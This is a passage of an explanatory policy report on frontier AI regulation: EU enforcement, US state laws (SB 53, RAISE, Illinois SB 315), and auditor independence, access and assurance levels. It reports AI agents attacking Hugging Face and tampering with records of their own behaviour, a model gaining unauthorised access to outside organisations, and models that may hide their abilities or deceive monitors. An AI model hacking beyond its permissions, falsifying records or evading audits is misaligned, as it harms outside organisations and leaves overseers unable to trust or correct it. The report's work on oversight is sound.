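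Euronews linked requests to OpenAI and Anthropic to two incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, and OpenAI describes the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack as a research prototype. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. If the exclusion applied, the AI Office would have trouble investigating some of the most dangerous models, because companies often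 use them internally first.

The AI Office has moved cautiously so far. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers a "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not enough. The office had imposed no fines by early September, according to the news site Forkast. It has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

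The EU may soon ask for more from outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on evaluators who work inside AI companies. The topics include what these evaluators should see, what they may publish, and when a company may redact their findings. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

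### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to The Next Web. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the AI Office had too few resources for the scale and complexity of its work. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

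By a rough calculation, the 36 staff could test fewer than 20 models a year, even if they did nothing else. This assumes that they work in teams of six and that each team tests one model for the Code's four compulsory risks in turn. At 20 business days per risk, each model would take 16 weeks. In reality, the staff must also read Model Reports, question companies and look into incidents.

The AI Office has also had difficulty recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that at least two of the office's staff had left for the UK's AISI that year. AISI had started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million.

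Replying for the Commission to a question from a Polish member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. She said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. Forkast later put the office's total staff at about 165 after a round of hiring. The EU's cybersecurity agency also helps the office.

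The difference between 36 and "over 40" matters little. The Commission's better argument is that developers and their outside evaluators do most of the testing, while the AI Office tests only selected models and can bring in experts. But Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess these models, so the AI Office may compete with developers for the same people. Its staff also need considerable expertise even to notice that a 20-day test was badly designed.

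Developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which results are conclusive and when to stop testing. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that they do not have to disclose these choices as decisions. More staff would not solve this problem. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

That criticism is too strong for signatories, which must justify their tiers to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions. But signatories may use different tiers, so officials cannot easily tell whether one company accepts risks that another would reject. The public has even less information, because it sees only summaries.

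## State laws on frontier developers in the United States

California, New York and Illinois rely more on publication than the EU does. Each has passed a law requiring the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. From 2028, Illinois will also require an outside audit of whether developers follow their frameworks.

### How the three laws came about

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. A California State Assembly committee called its approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom had vetoed. Initial proposals would have included third-party audits, according to the law firm Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell,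 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment she had negotiated with lawmakers (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced much of the original text with provisions similar to California's (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

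Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it on 6 July. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, a CPA Practice Advisor column for accountants, described their support as unusual for companies facing new regulation.

### Which companies and which risks

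All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The original RAISE Act covered only models whose computing also cost more than $100 million, but MultiState reports that the final version follows California's definition. Most duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

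A start-up that has raised billions from investors but earned only $400 million last year could therefore train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework. In California and Illinois, it would still have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents. But these duties would be hard to enforce, because the fines for breaking them apply only to large frontier developers.

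California and Illinois both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

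### The framework and the duty to follow it

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The Illinois list covers the same ten matters.

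As under the EU's Code, the developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards.

Since the start of 2026, California law has required a developer to follow its own framework, which was previously only a pledge. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

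### Reports on models and incidents

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that, much as it could under the pledge companies made in Seoul. The developer must also describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess risks, but the law does not require it to use any.

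Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, developers must also give the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

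California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. In California and Illinois, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident is narrow and covers four kinds of event. The first two, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if they result in death or bodily injury, so a company might not have to report a theft that has hurt nobody. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

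| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside assessors | Developer describes its use of them | Developer describes its use of them | Same, plus a yearly audit |

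Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The first view is more convincing for the framework and model reports, because a company can use nearly the same documents in all three states. The audit requirement is the main exception.

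### The audit New York dropped

MultiState reports that earlier drafts of the RAISE Act also required a third-party audit, but the final version does not. Some descriptions may still reflect the old text. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, for example, lists an audit requirement and a start date of July 2027. The official text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has no section on audits.

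New York added an office with the power to write detailed rules, as Pozza and colleagues note, and large developers will help pay for the state's oversight. The office might ask for more detail about outside assessors, but it would find it harder to restore the audit requirement by regulation because lawmakers deliberately left it out.

### The Illinois audit from hiring to publication

Section 10 of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets out the audit rules. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a company that first earns more than $500 million in 2028 qualifies at the start of 2029 and has until about 1 April to hire an auditor. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first reports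 may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

The developer chooses the auditor and does not need the state's approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. California regulated AI auditors in two September 2026 laws, SB 813 and AB 1405.

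In Illinois, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result. The EU's Digital Services Act also restricts what other work an auditor can do for the same client and how many years in a row it can audit that client. Illinois has no such explicit rules, so a consultancy could perhaps help write a developer's framework and audit it later the same year, although the auditing standards it must follow may rule that out.

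The auditor checks compliance with section 10, which covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries on internal use and the ban on misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the Act does not ask the auditor to confirm that the developer told the state about incidents within 72 hours. An auditor would still check whether the developer followed its own procedure for spotting incidents, because the framework must describe one.

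The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview engineers or run its own tests on a model. An auditor could argue that it needs test logs or internal messages, but it has no quick way to settle a disagreement over what is "reasonably necessary".

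The developer may impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to read documents at the developer's offices, sign confidentiality agreements, and accept limits on taking notes or keeping copies. These rules make sense for material that could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but an auditor that cannot keep notes will have trouble defending its conclusions if the company disputes them a year later.

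The auditor's report must contain:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10
- any material deviations, the explanation for them, and recommendations for complying better
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the people who worked on the audit
- any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them
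- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so they may have to go to court to see a redacted passage. The public gets most of the same document as the officials, unlike in the EU. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years after that.

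### Fines compared with revenue

A large frontier developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, depending on severity. Violations include skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, making misleading statements and failing to follow its own framework. California's limit is $1 million for every violation. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines.

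For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that the audit requirement covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours' worth. A $3 million fine is 0.6%, or a little over two days' worth. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue, and the EU's maximum fine for that company is around 600 times that amount.

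The total could still grow, because the attorney general can seek a fine for each violation. If a court counted ten broken promises separately, the maximum would be $28 million. But the Act does not explain how to count violations, and a court might treat a skipped safety test as a single violation even if millions of people then used the model for six months.

Neither state can use these penalties to stop a release. A company that expects to earn far more than $3 million by launching a model early might decide to pay the fine, though it would also have to consider the embarrassment of a published audit report and the risk of lawsuits under other laws, which the Act leaves intact.

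### What "substantially complied" means

Suppose two developers test their new models on the same 100 hacking tasks, and each model solves 55. The first developer's framework commits it to holding back any model that solves more than 50 until an outside team has tested its safeguards. This developer releases its model without that test, so the auditor must report a deviation. The second developer's framework commits it to "appropriate safeguards in light of test results". That developer releases its model with a simple filter, and the auditor has little basis to object.

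The second company gets the better audit report, although its model may be more dangerous. Compliance audits usually have this limit, but here the audited company has also written most of the criteria. A careful promise creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, so the company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording.

The first developer could also have raised the limit in its framework from 50 tasks to 60 before the release, then argued that it complied. It would have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, but it might have done so only after the model was on sale. The Act does not make clear which version binds the developer between the change and its publication.

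The Act does not define "substantially", which adds further uncertainty. If a developer promises outside testing for every model and does it for eleven out of twelve, an auditor might well find substantial compliance. That would be reasonable if the twelfth was a small update, but not if it was the company's most capable model. However, the Act penalises any failure to comply with the framework, and the severity of the failure affects only the size of the fine. A developer could therefore be found substantially compliant and still be fined for the one test it skipped.

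### What the audit could still achieve

Audits under the Illinois law could expose vague frameworks if auditors are candid. When a framework promises only "appropriate safeguards", the auditor's description of its methods would show how little it could check. Journalists and customers could then compare that report with one in which the auditor checked twenty precise commitments. But auditors will want the client to hire them again next year, and the Act asks them to recommend ways of complying better with section 10, not ways of writing a stricter framework.

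The audit also makes it easier to prove that a company broke its promises. An attorney general who suspects that a company skipped a test normally needs a whistleblower, a leaked document or an admission by the company. Under the Act, an expert who has seen internal records must report any material deviation in a signed document. This could be useful even with small fines, because employees who know that an auditor will ask for a test report next year are more likely to run the test and keep the records, though the auditor may not judge how good the test was.

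### When federal rules can replace the Illinois ones

Section 17 lets developers follow federal rules in place of the Act if the state's emergency management agency has designated them as equivalent. The federal rules must address catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and their requirements for incident reports and independent audits must be at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. The federal audits must cover incident reporting as well as risk assessment, although the Act does not clearly require its own audits to cover incident reporting.

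To use this option, a developer declares its intention to the agency. It then counts as complying with the Illinois law to the extent that it meets the federal standard. If it fails to meet that standard, it also violates the Illinois law, so the state can still fine it.

No federal rule seems close to qualifying. The June 2026 executive order on testing is voluntary and requires no audits. California has a similar clause, but it covers only incident reporting, and federal rules can qualify under it without requiring an audit. Neither clause lets federal law override the state laws. Whether federal law can do so is a separate question of preemption.

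### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

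Outsiders could read OpenAI's commitment but could not settle the dispute over what it had promised. An auditor under the Illinois rules would have had to reach a conclusion and sign the report. A company could still avoid a similar dispute in future by rewriting the ambiguous sentence in its own favour, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

The reporting rules were harder to apply in the summer, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *ASSURE Act* (2026), a web page about Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's new bill, calls it unclear whether that attack or any other incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody died, so the fourth part of the definition, on deception, is the most relevant. Some of the agents tampered with records of their own behaviour, and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could argue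 that the attack did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe large enough to count under the law.

Bauer-Kahan points out that much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports. Official information should improve a little in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will be anonymised and can only include reported incidents.

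### Recommendations to go further

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defend the basic idea behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that detailed rules may soon be outdated, so they think it makes sense to let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence, and use that evidence to write better laws. They recommend that California strengthen the system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and which incident reports to address first.

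SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services receives documents but has no express power to inspect a company or test a model. The Carnegie report benefits from its contributors' experience, but some of them now work for organisations affected by the law. One writer is at the Office of Emergency Services, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser is at OpenAI.

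Eight days later, Newsom's administration published more demanding recommendations. They followed his *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which described SB 53 as setting baseline requirements and cited recent cases of AI agents defeating companies' security measures. The administration wants independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January.

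### California's ASSURE Act bill

On 7 December 2026, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act (AB 1), which would turn many of these ideas into law. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Lawmakers may still change or reject the bill.

Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. These evaluators would not have to please the companies to keep their jobs, unlike METR at Anthropic or an auditor in Illinois.

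The bill would also change which developers are covered. It would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill's text. It would define large developers as those spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, instead of defining them by revenue. A well-funded start-up with $400 million in revenue would therefore count as a large developer if it spent that much.

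Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The definition of an incident would expand to cover events like those of summer 2026, and the normal reporting deadline would fall from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives were at imminent risk, the developer would have one hour to tell an authority. Unlike under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about it.

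Mowshowitz strongly supports AB 1 but expects lawmakers to fix technical problems in the text. California's attorney general is co-sponsoring both AB 1 and SB 27, a bill another legislator introduced the same day. SB 27 would go much further by limiting the share of computing power that companies may devote to AI research and possibly how fast they may make their models more capable.

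## Who may audit, who pays and what auditors can see

California's AB 1 would have the state assign evaluators to frontier developers. That would be unusual, because in most audit regimes the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

Suppose an audit firm earns $1 million a year from checking one developer's safety framework, and it finds that the developer skipped a test. The developer will soon choose next year's auditor, and a rival firm has a reputation for being easy to work with. Even without a bribe or threat, the lead auditor may decide that the skipped test was too minor to report.

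Brundage and colleagues warn that audits paid for by the company being audited can turn into rubber-stamping, even when the auditor's bias is unconscious. Evaluators that take no fee have a similar problem. METR, for example, needs the consent of OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their models again.

### Remedies for the conflict of interest

| Remedy | Where it applies | What it leaves unsolved |
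|---|---|---|
| No fee that depends on the result | Illinois, the EU's Digital Services Act, California's SB 813 | The auditor still wants next year's contract |
| No financial interest in the audited company | New York City, Illinois, California's AB 1405 | The auditor still depends on the fee |
| Rotation of auditors | Digital Services Act, after ten years | Ten years is a long time to depend on one client |
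| Pooled or public funding | Proposed by Anthropic, among others | The company may still choose the auditor |
| Assignment by a regulator | Proposed in AB 1 | The regulator needs expertise and may face political pressure |

Banning auditors from owning shares in their clients is complicated because many people who understand frontier models used to work at the companies that build them and still hold shares. If the company is private, they may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares directly in the audited company, while other team members would only have to disclose theirs.

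In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited all eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, for equal fees, and did no other work would get 12.5% from each, which is already above the lower limit. Few firms could probably win all eight contracts. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit. Rotating auditors is also difficult, because a company can only change auditors if another qualified auditor exists.

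Insurers, business customers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy could pay for audits instead. A 0.01% levy on developers with a combined annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $10 million a year. Insurers have good reason to want accurate audits of the risks they cover, since they lose money if they underestimate them, but they lack this incentive for harms outside their policies. Brundage and colleagues found too little evidence to recommend any one model and called for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

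Changing who pays is only a partial solution, because auditors paid from a pool still have a reason to please a developer that can choose which of them gets the money. AB 1 addresses the choice of evaluator directly, but a regulator that chose badly could leave every developer with the same weak evaluators.

### SB 813 and California's designated auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, has California's Government Operations Agency decide what qualifies an auditor as an independent verification organisation (IVO). By 1 January 2028, the agency must develop application requirements, criteria and procedures for suspending an IVO, according to the official text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

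An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. SB 813 keeps the usual practice of letting auditors take payment from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates if the payment does not depend on the results.

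SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Designation works more like a quality mark for auditors. The agency must also state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

SB 813 gives audits some weight in lawsuits over harm from a company's AI. An audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". For example, a developer whose model helped a hacker could show the court its audit report, and the victim's lawyer could reply that the auditor did not examine the risk of hacking.

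A 2025 version of the bill would have offered companies far more by creating a rebuttable presumption against liability for certified AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). A victim would have had to overcome that presumption to win. More companies would probably have sought audits, but they would also have had a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier.

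By June 2026 the bill had changed again and would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards for AI systems, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Instead, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency's main task is to set criteria for auditors, so two IVOs could judge the same model by different methods. Each IVO must report its methods to the agency and the legislature every year, which should at least make the differences visible.

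### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

The second law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. The agency must set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows its safety framework under SB 53 would probably count, but testing how well its model can hack probably would not. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, describes the law too broadly as prohibiting any unregistered AI audit.

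Registered auditors must follow these rules, among others:

- They may not have any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though they may accept reasonable pay for the audit.
- They may not audit a system or process that they helped to design or run.
- People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit lasts.
- A firm may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the same subject in the previous 12 months.
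- The audit report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had.
- The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Illinois does not explicitly ban auditors from auditing their own work. The rule on job offers is weaker than the one in the 2025 version of the bill, which also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor could apply for a job with the client days after signing a favourable report.

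Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and California's accountancy board handles complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules for people who are already regulated, but an accountancy licence is not evidence that someone can assess an AI model.

Other auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after a warning and a chance to fix the problem, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. AB 1405 sets no fines of its own, but a firm that lost its registration could no longer sell covered audits, which would be serious if it depends on them for income.

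The agency may have trouble discovering bad audits. AB 1405 provides for investigations after someone reports misconduct, much as New York City relies on complaints about hiring tools, but the auditor gives its report to the client and does not have to publish it or send it to the state. The most useful complaints may come from auditors' employees, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation.

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running an earlier version of the registry would have cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover $5 million and 50 auditors registered, each would pay $100,000 a year. A small non-profit might not be able to afford this, though a large accounting firm easily could. Lawmakers could keep fees lower by paying some of the cost from the state budget.

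### Whether to start with auditors or audits

Industry groups cited the lack of rules for auditors as a reason not to require audits. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They wanted independent auditors with recognised credentials, clear standards and consequences for misconduct. SB 813 and AB 1405 provide some of this, so the argument should weaken as the laws take effect.

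Illinois, by contrast, requires audits before anyone has set up a system for approving auditors. Its developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month as California's deadline for the IVO criteria and a year before AB 1405 requires registration. The first Illinois audits may therefore come from firms that no state has vetted. But firms have little reason to train AI auditors until someone has to hire them, so California's approach could produce a registry with few auditors.

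### Virginia's study and a federal draft

Virginia's bill HB 797, as introduced in January 2026, would have had the state's information technology agency license IVOs and would have created an advisory board on AI safety, according to VPAP (2026), a website that tracks Virginia politics.

Lawmakers turned the bill into a study. The final act, in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology to examine whether a framework for IVOs is feasible. The commission must consider, among other things, whether measurable indicators of risk exist and what a framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also examine whether a state agency could run a licensing scheme. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. Lawmakers gave it $25,000, which is enough to review other states' laws and interview experts but not to try out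 any audits.

A draft federal bill that two members of Congress released in June 2026 goes further than California or Virginia. A federal centre would license IVOs, and large frontier developers would have to retain one every six months. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, developers would also have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to staff.

### From queries to documents and staff

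A qualified, independent auditor can still miss a serious problem if it has too little access to the system. For example, if a new model refuses all 100 hacking tasks an auditor gives it, the auditor cannot tell from the refusals alone whether the model lacks the ability or has only learned to refuse.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it could add in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Query ("black-box") | The model's answers, sometimes with its chain of thought | The reasoning may suggest that the model knows how to do the tasks |
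| Partial internal ("grey-box") | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word | The auditor can see how close the model came to answering |
| Full internal ("white-box") | The model's weights and activity, and the ability to retrain it | The auditor can train the refusals away and run the tasks again |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, internal test results, interviews | The company's own tests may already have found the ability |

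*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that full access to a model's internals and to information beyond the model itself allows much more scrutiny than queries alone. It also argues that auditors must disclose their access and methods so that readers can interpret the results. For example, a finding of no dangerous abilities is much weaker evidence after a week of queries than after a month of retraining the model.

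*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the minimum for any informative audit. Queries give direct evidence about the system, work on any type of model, are easy to repeat and expose less of the developer's technology. The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the minimum for an informative audit can still be too little for a rigorous one.

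The access an auditor needs depends on the question. An auditor can calculate a hiring tool's impact ratio from the tool's scores and applicant data. To find out whether a developer followed its own safety framework, the auditor mainly needs documents and interviews. Access to the model's internals matters most when checking a model for hidden abilities.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a separate part of access. For example, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels that combine access to the model with information about it. Queries and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while partial internal access would suit a significant jump in ability and full access a much bigger one.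 The paper links these levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which does not explain what each standard means. The proposed levels are a useful starting point for negotiations, but the AI Office could interpret the Code differently.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit of a frontier developer should state how much confidence readers can have in its conclusions, using a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The cost figures are rough estimates from January 2026.

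| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal information | Undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Partial internal access, internal documents, interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
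| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, staff and decisions | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As above, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1 the auditor largely trusts what the company tells it. At level 2 it repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. A level 3 auditor also tracks the company's use of computing power, because a large unexplained amount could point to a secret training run. A level 4 auditor assumes that the company is trying to deceive it. Audits at this level could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

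Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible when they wrote. They also want someone other than the audited company to pay level 3 auditors, so the strictest audits may not be possible without new funding as well as new technology.

An auditor could rate its own work at too high a level, so the proposal includes a non-profit oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of listed American companies. It would inspect audits and withdraw credentials from bad auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out these audits, which is a reason for some caution about its cost estimates and its support for the audits.

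### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons to limit access. The word probabilities that help an auditor can also help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Auditors often need a version of the model without safeguards, which would be dangerous if someone stole it. An auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally pass ideas between them. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long audit can delay a release.

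Other industries have dealt with many of these problems. When one company considers buying another, a "clean team" may read confidential files but take no part in decisions where the information would create a conflict. Charnock and colleagues describe similar safeguards for AI. A developer can give auditors temporary accounts limited to the files they need, log their activity, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Auditors can also run some internal tests through a controlled connection, without receiving a copy of the model's weights.

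A more ambitious solution is a secure enclave, protected hardware that runs the auditor's test on the developer's model without revealing the model to the auditor or the test questions to the developer. By January 2026, the non-profit OpenMined had tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

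These safeguards weaken the case for refusing access altogether, but someone must still decide when a limit is justified. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to resolve these disputes quickly. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do best to refuse access.

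### The supply and cost of auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety tests of frontier AI at the end of 2025. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. AISI had more than 100 technical staff, but as a government body it cannot freely take on work for private clients. Eight organisations, all in the United States or the United Kingdom, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards.

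Many firms can test whether an intruder could break into a company's network, but far fewer know how to protect model weights or find weaknesses specific to AI. A large accounting firm could lead an audit and hire specialists for the rest, as long as one lead auditor took responsibility for the whole audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics to do some of the work. They think there could soon be enough auditors for the lower assurance levels, but not for the highest ones.

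A level 2 audit costs an estimated $1 million, which is also the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. A company could skip one such audit and be no worse off financially, so the first fine adds little incentive to have it done. However, an Illinois compliance audit may cost less than a level 2 audit, and later fines are higher.

Auditors face legal risks. A developer whose share price fell after a critical report could sue the auditor, which usually has far less money, so some auditors may refuse to examine the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues support limited legal protection for careful auditors, but not so much that neither auditor nor developer is liable when something goes wrong.

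### Researchers who test without permission

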